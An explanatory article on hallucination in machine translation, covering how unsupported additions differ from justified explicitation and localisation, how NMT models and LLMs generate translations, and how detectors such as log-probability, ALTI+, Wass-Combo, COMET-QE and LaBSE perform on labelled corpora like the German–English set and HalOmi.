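# Hallucination in machine translation by language models: how unsupported content is defined, detected and told apart from justified adaptation

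## What it means for a source text to support a translation

Machine translation uses software to turn a text in one language, the source, into a text in another, the target. Until a few years ago, that software was usually a neural machine translation (NMT) model, a network that only translates. Now it is often a large language model (LLM), a general text generator that translates when prompted. Both kinds of model sometimes produce hallucinations, which are target content that neither the source nor its context supports. A line of repeated words is easy to recognise as a hallucination, but two extra words in a fluent sentence are harder to identify as one because good human translators also add words.

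Take a notice on the door of a town hall in France: "Le 14 juillet, la mairie est fermée." It could become any of these in English:

- Literal: "On 14 July, the town hall is closed."
- Clarified: "On 14 July, the French national holiday, the town hall is closed."
- Localised for American readers: "On July 14, city hall is closed."
- Invented: "On 14 July, the town hall is closed for repairs."

The words "the French national holiday" have no counterpart in the French sentence, but the notice's usual readers know that the day is the national holiday. Adding those words is explicitation, which means writing out something that the original only implies and that its readers can gather from the context or situation. Bar-Ilan University's *Explicitation in Translation* credits the linguists Vinay and Darbelnet with the term. Localisation means changing a text to suit the language, conventions and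 culture of a new audience, and it can involve much more than reordering a date. Adaptation can cover both. The mention of repairs is not adaptation, because nothing in the notice or in what its readers could be expected to know accounts for it.

An addition is target content with no counterpart in the source. "The French national holiday" and "for repairs" are both additions, but an addition may or may not be justified. An omission is source content with no counterpart in the target, such as the date missing from "The town hall is closed". A mistranslation renders source content incorrectly, as "On 14 June" would. There is no sharp line between mistranslation and hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. It classes "Jerry didn't go to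 the bookstore" as an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the source, though many evaluators would mark it as a bad mistranslation. It classes "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" as an extrinsic hallucination, because the source neither confirms nor contradicts the friend.

Whether a source text supports an addition can depend on its context. Communes around Geneva also call their town hall a *mairie*, but 14 July is an ordinary working day there. If a notice on a Geneva *mairie* said it was closed on 14 July, a translation that added "the French national holiday" would describe the date correctly but give readers a reason for the closure that the notice neither stated nor implied. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, report a real case from their work at the translation company Language Weaver. An English sentence mentioned the acceleration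 of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named North Korea as the program's owner. They class the name as an invention. A translator could have defended the same words if the previous sentence had mentioned North Korea. They accept as correct an Italian translation of "Al's was around the corner" that added the word for "shop" after the English "Al's".

Whether a source text supports a translation also depends on the brief, the instructions that set out what the translation is for, who will read it and how free it may be. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme of translation errors, defines accuracy as reflecting the source's meaning "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", but exempts any differences that the specifications authorise. The *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) of AUSIT, Australia's professional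 body for translators, forbids members to add anything to the content and intent of a message. It also requires translators to find out the purpose of a translation before they start, and to deliver something in keeping with it. The note about the holiday would probably be acceptable in a tourist leaflet but probably not in a court exhibit.

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Ji and colleagues found that most of the earlier literature on translation used the word only for output completely disconnected from the source, a definition that would exclude "for repairs". *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) includes any failure to follow the translation instruction: the wrong language, a refusal, irrelevant text. Vasileva and Sim prefer "overgeneration" as the broad term for extra output of any sort, whether invented, explanatory or justified. Hallucination rates from two studies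 may therefore measure quite different things.

### Support is not the same as truth

Agreement with the source is usually called faithfulness, and agreement with the world is called factuality. A translation can have one without the other. If a French notice says only that the town hall is closed, "closed for repairs" is a hallucination even when builders really are at work inside, because the repairs are not mentioned in the French. "The town hall is closed" is the right translation even if the notice is out of date and the building is open.

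In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy in machine-written summaries of BBC articles. They called a summary hallucinated if it contained a span of words that the article did not support, but did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. For example, one system dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such factual hallucinations where they made a summary better, but in their data, over 90% of the hallucinations that added material from outside the article were wrong.

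A true sentence can also be an error if the source does not support it. *FaithBench* (2024), another benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though real water is odourless.

Professional translators follow much the same rule. AUSIT's *Code of Ethics* of 1995 required interpreters and translators to convey "patent untruths" accurately as presented. The 2012 code applies a similar rule about "obvious untruths" only to interpreters. Under that code, translators should use their judgement in pointing out factual inaccuracies to the client, unless the job requires an exact, certified reproduction. Both codes forbid altering the content of a message, so translators may not silently correct errors in the text.

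LLMs sometimes correct errors in a source without saying so. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models write sentences from short lists of facts, some of which the researchers had falsified. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly. This seems to be rare. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, outputs from falsified lists scored only about 0.05 lower than outputs from true ones. The scorer was an LLM, and the gap was 0.18 when a second LLM, which agreed less well with human annotators, did the scoring. The task was also not translation, and a full sentence may constrain a model more than a list of facts does, so these results are at best a rough guide.

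### How the two kinds of model write a translation

NMT models and LLMs both build a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The same formula describes both:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

x is the input, y is the whole translation, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is all the tokens before it. ∏ means multiplying over all positions. The probability of a translation is therefore the probability of its first token given the input, times the probability of its second token given the input and the first token, and so on.

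An example with made-up numbers shows how an invention gets into a translation. Suppose the model has written "On 14 July, the town hall is closed" and now gives a full stop a probability of 0.90 and the word "for" a probability of 0.04. Software that always takes the likeliest token prints the full stop. Software that samples in proportion to the probabilities writes "for" about four times in a hundred. The prefix y_<t then ends in "closed for" and needs a noun, but nothing in the French corresponds to one. If "repairs" has a probability of 0.3 at that point, the probability of continuing with "for repairs" is 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012, or about 12 samples in a thousand. Each factor in the formula measures how likely a token is, not whether the source supports it, so a fluent invention can be quite likely.

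The two kinds of model differ in what x is and how it affects the output. In a typical NMT model, an encoder network converts the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers). At each step, a decoder network uses those vectors and the tokens it has already produced to generate the next token. Developers train the two networks together on sentences paired with their translations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) studies one family of such models, M2M-100, which covers 100 languages and had a training set of 7.5 billion sentences.

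An LLM usually has only a decoder, and its input x is the whole prompt, in which the instruction to translate and the source text form one sequence of tokens. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, most of it in one language at a time and much of it English, and then train it to follow instructions. A translation is only one plausible continuation of the prompt. If the source text is the French for "What is seven times eight?", another plausible continuation is "Fifty-six", which is a correct answer but not a translation.

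In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models translated questions and exercises into English, and a newer LLM sorted the results by type of error. One category covered inventing content, replacing the source with something unrelated, and answering or explaining the task instead of translating it. These errors appeared in 5% of the translations by GPT-4o-mini, 15% of those by Llama-3.1-8B and 31% of those by Mistral-7B. All three models were old by 2026. Much of the input was questions, which a model may answer instead of translating, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary prose.

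### How researchers look for unsupported content

Quality estimation is the most general tool. A model scores the translation against the source, without a human reference translation. Researchers can then treat every segment (usually a sentence) that scores below some threshold as suspect.

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. Models such as LaBSE produce embeddings in which sentences with similar meanings lie close together, even across languages. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A translation about something else scores low, but one extra phrase on the right topic barely changes the score, and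 Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE inadequate for such cases.

Word alignment is more fine-grained. A program links each target word to the source words it translates, and any target word left unlinked is a candidate addition. In the town hall example, both "for repairs" and "the French national holiday" would be unlinked, so the alignment cannot be used to distinguish them.

Any method's output has to be checked against human labels. A label can cover a whole segment or, in span annotation, the exact words that are wrong. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, asked for the first and last character of each error and a severity, minor or major, in its 2026 task on error spans (WMT, 2026). Omissions need a separate convention because missing content has no characters in the translation to mark.

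Three numbers summarize a detector's performance. Precision is the share of flagged segments that contain a hallucination. Recall is the share of segments containing a hallucination that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low. Accuracy, the share of all segments that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless here because if 1% of segments contain a hallucination, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

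The same rarity wrecks precision. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags only 5% of sound translations, and run it on 10,000 segments:

| Share of segments with a hallucination | Real cases | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |

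The detector is the same in every row. It looks excellent on a test set that is half hallucinations. When only 1% of segments are hallucinations, more than five out of six alarms are false, because the detector wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 sound segments (5%) and correctly flags 90 of the 100 hallucinated ones (90%). Its developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the alarms to be real.

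Both the high and low rates in the table are realistic, except for the balanced test set in the top row. Guerreiro and colleagues found hallucination rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mostly those with little training text. When they added small errors, such as misspellings, to English sentences and counted only collapses in translation quality, the average rate was below 0.3% for every model they tested.

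In Vasileva and Sim's study, translators found overgenerations in 22 of 197 segments (11%) of English–Italian output. An alignment-based detector caught 17 of them and raised 59 false alarms, for a recall of 0.77, a precision of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.35. Precision was low partly because overgenerations were rare and partly because the detector flagged about a third of the sound segments. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 2% if only 1% of segments contained overgenerations.

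Someone still has to read what a detector flags and decide which additions to keep. Three questions therefore matter for any study of hallucination: what the study counts as one, why the model produced it, and whether a detector can tell it from an adaptation a good translator would make on purpose.

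## The German–English study that set the categories and compared the first detectors

The first studies of hallucination in machine translation provoked it on purpose. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found that they could make NMT models of many common designs produce output "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers usually cite the study as Lee et al., after co-author Katherine Lee.) The researchers took a sentence that a model translated acceptably, inserted an extra word, and had the model translate it again. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost nothing with the old one.

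Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a version of this test with fixed thresholds. They used an adjusted form of BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between two texts from 0 to 1. A sentence failed if its original translation scored above 0.09 against a human reference and the translation of its altered version scored below 0.01 against the original translation. Sentences that the model had memorised from its training data failed far more often than others.

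Misspellings can have the same effect. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) deleted a few letters from an English passage about Republicans living abroad. The Chinese translation had been fine before the change, but afterwards it became a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

Raunak and colleagues also described hallucinations that occur without tampering. They sorted these into detached output, which is fluent but unrelated to the source, and oscillatory output, which repeats itself. One of their models translated a German sentence about the need for thorough inspections as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

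Provoked failures are easy to collect, but a detector that catches them may not catch natural ones. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, therefore searched ordinary output for hallucinations and had professional translators label what they found. (Nuno Guerreiro also led the 2023 study of the M2M-100 models.)

### The corpus and its categories

Guerreiro and colleagues trained a small NMT model, with about 77 million parameters, to translate German into English. They had 5.8 million sentence pairs from WMT's 2018 news translation task and used two thirds for training. From the remaining third they discarded pairs whose sides did not seem to match, which left about 1.3 million German sentences for the model to translate.

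The 1.3 million translations were too many to read, and a random sample would have contained few hallucinations. Earlier studies had reported rates of 0.2% to 2% on text similar to the training data, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected the low end of that range. They ran ten detection methods over the translations and took the 250 that each method scored worst. For each method, they then drew 250 more from roughly the worst 5,000 (about 0.4% of all the translations). This gave them 3,415 different translations to label.

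The two translators who did the labelling had passed a test and attended three one-hour training sessions. They saw a source sentence and its translation, marked the translation correct or incorrect, and answered yes-or-no questions about what was wrong with the incorrect ones. There were three categories of hallucination:

- **Oscillatory:** the translation wrongly repeats words or phrases. A German sentence explaining that an impossible compromise is called an aporia became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
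- **Strongly detached:** the translation is mostly fluent, and much of it, but not all, has no basis in the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."
- **Fully detached:** the translation is mostly fluent and has nothing to do with the source. An invitation to move into the rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

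Omissions and mistranslated names or dates were counted as other errors, however serious, because a wrong name is still an attempt to translate something in the source. By this narrower definition, "closed for repairs" would probably count as one of the other errors, since the rest of the sentence is right.

Both translators labelled the same 400 translations so that the researchers could measure agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

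| Label | Translations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 0.89 |
| Oscillatory | 86 | 0.86 |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 0.45 |
| Other error | 1,073 | not given as one category |
| Correct | 2,048 | 0.62 |

The translators agreed closely on output that was repetitive or entirely unrelated, and much less on output that was partly right. For example, in one case labelled as strong detachment, the German "Ich freue mich über jeden Tag, wo es mir so gut geht!" says that the speaker is glad of every day they feel so well, but the model wrote "I look forward to seeing you every day!" With a different preposition, "ich freue mich" does mean "I look forward to", so another annotator could reasonably call this a bad mistranslation instead.

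The 294 hallucinations make up 9% of the corpus, but that is not the model's hallucination rate, because the corpus contains only translations that the ten methods had picked out as the worst of 1.3 million. Even so, 60% of the translations in the corpus were correct.

### How the first detectors work

The simplest detector counts repeated four-word sequences. It flags a translation if the most frequent sequence in the translation occurs at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source, and the translation is among the lowest-scoring 1% on a measure of quality. In the aporia example, "is the name of" occurs twice in the translation, while no four-word sequence occurs more than once in the German. The detector misses this example because the difference is only one.

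A second approach uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. The length-normalised sequence log-probability is

(1/L) ∑ log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

L is the number of tokens in the translation, and the sum runs over all of them. Scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means the model is more confident. Without dividing by L, long translations would tend to score lower than short ones, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

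Suppose a model gives each of the ten tokens in "On 14 July, the town hall is closed." (counting punctuation) a probability of 0.9. The score is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the model adds the invented words "for repairs", with the probabilities of 0.04 and 0.3 from the earlier example, the sum is 10 × (−0.105) − 3.22 − 1.20 = −5.48, and dividing by 12 gives −0.46, which is clearly lower. In a sentence of 40 tokens, the same two words would bring the score down only to −0.21, because the other 38 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, would dilute their effect.

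Other detectors use attention weights. Each time the decoder writes a token, it gives every source token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers had noticed that in some hallucinations most of the weight fell on the end-of-sentence marker in the source, which carries little information. One detector measures the share of attention on this marker. Another measures the share of source words whose total weight over the whole translation is below 0.2. If seven words out of ten fall below 0.2, the score is 0.7, and the translation may draw little on most of the sentence.

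Another detector tests whether the model would produce the same translation again. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that the model translates the same sentence slightly differently each time. The detector compares ten of these translations with the original translation and treats the original as suspect if they have little in common with it.

COMET, by contrast, is a separate neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation, given the source and a human reference translation. COMET-QE scores translations without the reference, which makes it a form of quality estimation. Guerreiro and colleagues included COMET to see how much a reference would help, even though people who already have a good human translation have little need for a machine one.

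### What the comparison found

Sequence log-probability performed best among the methods that need no reference translation, and about as well as COMET. It was the best method for detecting strongly detached output. For fully detached output, log-probability, COMET and one of the attention measures all did well. COMET was best for oscillatory output, and COMET-QE performed nearly the same.

The repetition counter made no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory cases. A related rule flags a translation if the model gave the same one for several different sources. It flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct.

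The two attention measures were designed to detect the same pattern but gave very different results. Nearly all the translations with heavy attention on the end marker were correct. The measure of ignored source words came second to log-probability, but log-probability also found almost every hallucination that this measure found. The ignored-words measure was the best method for finding omissions, which makes sense because a model that skips part of a sentence gives that part little attention.

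COMET-QE was among the worst at finding hallucinations, which surprised Guerreiro and colleagues because it usually rates translations about as well as COMET does. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but the great majority of those had ordinary errors. It missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations. When Guerreiro and colleagues used it as a second check on translations that log-probability had flagged, it discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations among them.

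They suspected the training data, because quality estimation models learn mostly from ratings of reasonable translations and so learn little about telling a bad translation from a disastrous one. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, plotted COMET-QE's scores on the same corpus and found no separation between hallucinations and lesser errors. COMET-QE may also have relied too much on fluency. It did catch oscillatory output, whose English is visibly wrong, whereas a hallucination such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is good English.

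Results from a newer model, CometKiwi, support the explanation about training data. CometKiwi learned from more than a million human ratings, including ratings of hallucinations. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, compared it with COMET-QE using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other translation. COMET-QE scored 70% and CometKiwi 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gain was much smaller when the threshold was set to catch 90% of hallucinations. At that level, COMET-QE wrongly flagged 57% of other translations and CometKiwi 54%.

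### Measuring the source's contribution

If a hallucination is output that has lost its connection to the source, it should be possible to measure that connection inside the model. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, a method that estimates how much each output token depends on the source and how much on the target tokens already written.

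A network of this type has several layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token by adding up pieces that come from other tokens. The closer a piece is to the total, the larger the share ALTI+ assigns to its token. Suppose the new vector (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) from one token and (1, 1) from another. Adding up the differences in each position gives a distance from the total of 2 for (3, 1) and 4 for (1, 1). The size of the total, measured in the same way, is 6. Subtracting each distance from 6 leaves 4 and 2, so the tokens contribute two thirds and one third. ALTI+ calculates these shares in every layer, multiplies them along each path from an input token to an output token, and adds up the products.

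Dale and colleagues averaged the source's share for each output token over the translation and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. This worked very well for fully detached output. With the threshold set to catch 90% of those cases, 67% of the translations ALTI+ flagged were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. For hallucinations of all kinds, the figures were 12.5% for ALTI+ and 13.9% for log-probability, both poor given that flagging the entire corpus would have yielded about 9.5%.

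Dale and colleagues think the averaging may be responsible. If ten tokens each draw 60% from the source and two invented ones draw only 20%, the average is still 53%. ALTI+ can detect a translation that is invented throughout, but two invented words hardly lower its score.

Low source contribution is not a universal sign of hallucination either. Xu and colleagues used layerwise relevance propagation to measure contributions in English–Chinese hallucinations that they had provoked with misspellings, stray capitals and inserted words. The source contributed slightly more to these hallucinations than to normal translations, but its contribution came from a few words, and from the same ones at almost every step. The study differs from Dale and colleagues' in its languages, its method and its use of provoked errors, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

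### Comparing attention with that of good translations

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues used it to measure how unusual a translation's attention is. They averaged the attention each source token received over all the steps of the translation, which gives a distribution over the source sentence. They scored this distribution in two ways.

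The simpler score compares the average attention on each source token with an even distribution. If a source has four tokens with average attention of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an even distribution would give each 0.25. The distance is half the sum of the differences, ½ × (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45, so 45% of the attention would have to move to make the distribution even. A distribution of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 scores only 0.1.

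The other score uses real translations for comparison:

1. Collect attention distributions from 250,000 translations that COMET rates highly.
2. Pick up to 1,000 of them whose translations are within 10% of the length of the one being tested.
3. Compute the cost of turning the test distribution into each of these, where the cost is the amount of attention moved times the number of positions it moves.
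4. Average the four lowest costs. A high average means that even the most similar good translations had quite different attention.

The combined detector, Wass-Combo, needs no labelled hallucinations. It uses the simpler score when attention is extremely uneven and the comparison with real translations otherwise.

The table gives Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues' results on the corpus. Each figure is the percentage of other translations that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the cases in that column, so lower is better.

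| Detector | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words | 8.5 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 72.8 |
| Log-probability | 4.6 | 73.0 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| ALTI+ | 2.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 66.3 |
| Wass-Combo | 3.6 | 41.4 | 64.6 | 47.6 |
| CometKiwi | 33.7 | 23.8 | 43.0 | 53.6 |

Of the five detectors, ALTI+ was best on fully detached output and CometKiwi on the other two categories, while Wass-Combo had the fewest false alarms overall. LaBSE, the sentence-embedding model, beat all five on both kinds of detached output. Wass-Combo missed translations that simply copied the German, because a model copying word by word attends to the source in an orderly way. It also missed mild repetitions such as "in design and design".

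The false alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary text, because every translation in the corpus had already been flagged as suspicious by some detector. But a detector that has to flag nearly half of the sound translations to catch 90% of the hallucinations is not much use on its own. The figures for strongly detached output are the most discouraging, because that category is the closest of the three to a fluent translation with something added.

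### Replacing hallucinations with better translations

Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair the hallucinations they had detected. Their method, DeHallucinator, flags translations with low log-probability, uses the same model to generate ten alternatives with Monte Carlo dropout, and keeps the alternative that COMET-QE scores highest.

They tested the repair on 200 flagged translations from the corpus. Translators judged 33% of them correct before the repair and 85% afterwards. The hallucination rate fell to about a third of its earlier level, and almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. One German sentence was about mobile phones that can do everything except the laundry and the vacuuming, but the original translation described friendly and helpful staff. The repaired translation was about mobile phones, although it ended with "dustproofing" instead of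 vacuuming.

COMET-QE was useful here, despite failing badly as a detector, because choosing the best of ten translations of one sentence is a different task from finding a few hallucinations among a million sentences. The ten translations also usually included a decent one. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that most hallucinations came from bad luck during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair and probably have deeper causes in the training data.

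The figure of 85% depends heavily on the sample. Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 sentences from the same corpus, more than half of them hallucinations. Three annotators judged 20% of the original translations correct. Repair raised that share to 54% when translations were selected with COMET-QE, 49% with ALTI+ and 56% with LaBSE. All three methods cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, in good agreement with the original result, but nearly half of the repaired translations still contained an error or a hallucination.

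### How far the results carry over

The corpus covers one language pair and one small model. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues report similar trends for translation from Romanian and Nepali into English, where they had to derive hallucination labels from general quality ratings.

When Vasileva and Sim tested their own detectors on the hallucinations in this corpus, they found that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appeared as the translation 104 times, always for unrelated sources, and thought the data looked synthetic. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as natural output from their model. Their account is plausible because they found that the fully detached translations contained long stretches of text that were frequent in the training data, and a model trained on many hotel reviews may well repeat phrases from them.

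The counts are harder to explain. Guerreiro and colleagues mention only 44 distinct texts among the 118 fully detached translations, so a single sentence could account for at most 75 of them, if the other 43 texts each occurred once. The original set has 294 hallucinations, but Vasileva and Sim's has 380 examples, and Dale and colleagues count 323. Part of the difference may arise because some translations carry more than one label and some longer outputs begin with the sentence about the staff. Vasileva and Sim also found examples that add nothing to the source, such as "Brussels" for a German fragment about a recording made in Brussels in June.

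Whatever the exact number, the excellent scores on fully detached output come from a small variety of sentences, so a detector that recognises one unrelated hotel review will score very well on this corpus.

ALTI+ and the attention measures are also harder to apply to LLMs. They need the model's internal values, so only someone who runs the model can use them, and most commercial LLM services return just text and, at best, some token probabilities. Vasileva and Sim had no attention weights when they evaluated translations, so they used word alignment instead. ALTI+ and Wass-Combo are also designed for models with a separate encoder, which most LLMs lack, so they would need adapting even for an LLM whose weights are public.

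Token probabilities are easier to get, but log-probability misses an invention made of likely words. If a model gave "for" a probability of 0.6 and "repairs" 0.7, the town hall sentence would score −0.16, very close to the −0.11 of the correct version. There are signs of this even in the NMT data, where Dale and colleagues found that the strongly detached translations fell into two groups on both log-probability and ALTI+. One group scored like fully detached output, and the other like ordinary errors, which those methods could hardly tell from correct translations. Recent LLMs produce almost no hallucinations on the sentences in this corpus, so the inventions still to be found in their output are likely to be less conspicuous.

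None of these detectors was designed to recognise a justified addition. The annotators saw each sentence without its context or a translation brief, and their labels had no category for explicitation. Log-probability and ALTI+, like word alignment, might well fail to distinguish a justified addition such as "the French national holiday" from an unsupported one such as "for repairs".

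## Labelled collections in many languages, and how well detectors and people agree

The German–English corpus could not show which detectors would also work for Yoruba or Kashmiri, so Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, *HalOmi*, to find out. It has 2,865 translations in 18 directions. Ten of the directions pair English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, languages with plenty of training text. Six pair English with Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, which have little. The other two run between Spanish and Yoruba, which the model's training data paired with English but never with each other.

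### How HalOmi's makers chose and labelled translations

All the translations in HalOmi come from one NMT model, the 600-million-parameter version of Meta's NLLB-200, which is the smallest. Dale and colleagues chose it because it was the most popular model in its family and probably the one that hallucinated most. They took source sentences from FLORES-200, a standard translation test set, and for some languages they added comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which are messier. They blocked the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens, so HalOmi can contain few of the oscillatory hallucinations that were common in the German–English corpus.

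Dale and colleagues chose about a quarter of the translations at random. For the rest, they used existing detectors to favour suspicious translations or to pick the worst ones. Hallucinations appear in at least 3% of the translations in every direction and omissions in at least 17%, but because of this selection, neither figure shows how often these errors normally occur.

The dataset also has only 144 to 197 translations in each direction, and Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, counted only seven hallucinations among the English–Russian ones. With so few, a detector's recall drops from 86% to 71% if it catches five of them instead of six.

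Two professional translators worked on each language after passing a qualifying test. One labelled the translations and the other reviewed the labels. The reviewer could see the first translator's decisions, so this procedure does not measure how often two translators working separately would agree.

The translators marked the exact words that were hallucinated in the target or omitted from the source. To separate hallucinations from mistranslations, they asked three questions about each wrong word in the target:

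- Does it belong to the same general category of meaning as some source word?
- Does it have a semantic connection with that word?
- Is there any reasonable theory of how the model got from one to the other?

A word counted as a hallucination only if it failed all three tests. By this standard, "On 14 June" is a mistranslation, because June and July are both months. "For repairs" is probably a hallucination, although an annotator could argue that closing a building has some connection with repairing it.

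HalOmi grades the severity of a hallucination by its length. One or two invented words make a word-level hallucination, three or more make a partial one, and a full one covers everything except perhaps a word or two. An invented phrase such as "for repairs" therefore counts as word-level in HalOmi, whereas the German–English study has no label for it. The scale does not measure harm, so an invented "not" ranks below three invented words of padding.

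### A much larger collection

*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection more than 120 times the size of HalOmi. It has 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per pair, divided into training, development and test sets. Professional translators annotated the samples at span level, under quality control. The paper also tests automatic translation metrics and LLMs as baseline detectors. Its abstract describes hallucinations only briefly, as output that may be fluent but is unfaithful to the source. The abstract does not name the systems that produced the translations or give any baseline scores, so it provides no results to compare with HalOmi's.

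HAT is large enough that even if only 1% of its samples contained a hallucination, it would have about 90 such samples per language pair, compared with seven for English–Russian in HalOmi. HAT would also give developers enough examples to train a detector, which HalOmi does not.

Another drawback of HalOmi is that its labels describe the mistakes of an NMT model from 2022. A detector that finds those mistakes may not find those of leading LLMs, which, according to *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), hallucinate on practically none of the sentences in established test sets.

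### Comparing meanings across languages

External detectors do not use the internals of the translation model. The simplest, LaBSE, compares the embeddings of the source and the translation. BLASER-QE takes embeddings from another multilingual model, SONAR, and passes them to a network trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning. A third method uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the translation does not follow from the source, it may contain an addition, and if the source does not follow from the translation, something may be missing.

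Dale and colleagues compared these methods with internal ones such as log-probability and ALTI+, which need access to the translation model. They used a version of AUROC that counts how often a detector ranks the worse of two translations as more suspicious, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the average scores for detecting hallucinations and omissions together:

| Detector | Type | High-resource directions | Low-resource directions |
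|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Internal | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ALTI+ | Internal | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| COMET-QE | External | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LaBSE | External | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| NLI | External | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| BLASER-QE | External | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The internal methods did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but LaBSE lost its large lead and NLI fell almost to chance. Dale and colleagues attribute these drops to most external models having too little training text in these languages. A translation model's own probabilities, by contrast, are available for any language it translates.

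Their main finding, that internal methods keep working where external ones fail, needs some qualification. On this combined measure, LaBSE fell only to the level of the internal methods, which was not high. The internal methods had a clearer advantage over most external ones in low-resource languages when the task was to detect hallucinations alone. BLASER-QE was an exception throughout, and beat the internal methods in low-resource languages too. Scores also varied widely around the averages. LaBSE scored 0.82 from English into Yoruba but 0.57 from Kashmiri into English.

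Wass-Combo, the attention-based detector that had the fewest false alarms overall on the German–English corpus, scored only 0.53 for hallucinations, averaged over all directions, against 0.79 for log-probability and 0.78 for LaBSE. Dale and colleagues had nearly reproduced its original results on the older corpus, so an error in their implementation is unlikely to be the reason. They found that NLLB puts about 75% of its attention on the end-of-sentence marker, which may hide the differences that Wass-Combo relies on, but leaving the marker out hardly helped.

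They also checked whether provoked errors are a fair substitute for natural ones. To provoke errors, they weakened the connection between the decoder and the source by multiplying the output of the relevant attention layers by 0.3, then had the new translations annotated in the same way. Log-probability scored higher than ALTI+ on natural hallucinations (0.79 against 0.74) but lower on provoked ones (0.72 against 0.83), so testing only on provoked errors would give the wrong ranking of the two methods for natural ones.

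For single words, Dale and colleagues tried a variant of log-probability that compares the model's probability for a word with and without the source. If "July" has a probability of 0.9 with the French notice and 0.05 with an empty source, the difference in logs is 2.9, so the word depends on the French. If "repairs" has a probability of 0.3 either way, the difference is zero, so the source has no effect on the word's probability. In high-resource languages this variant worked better than ordinary log-probability. ALTI+ did better still, and a combination of methods did best.

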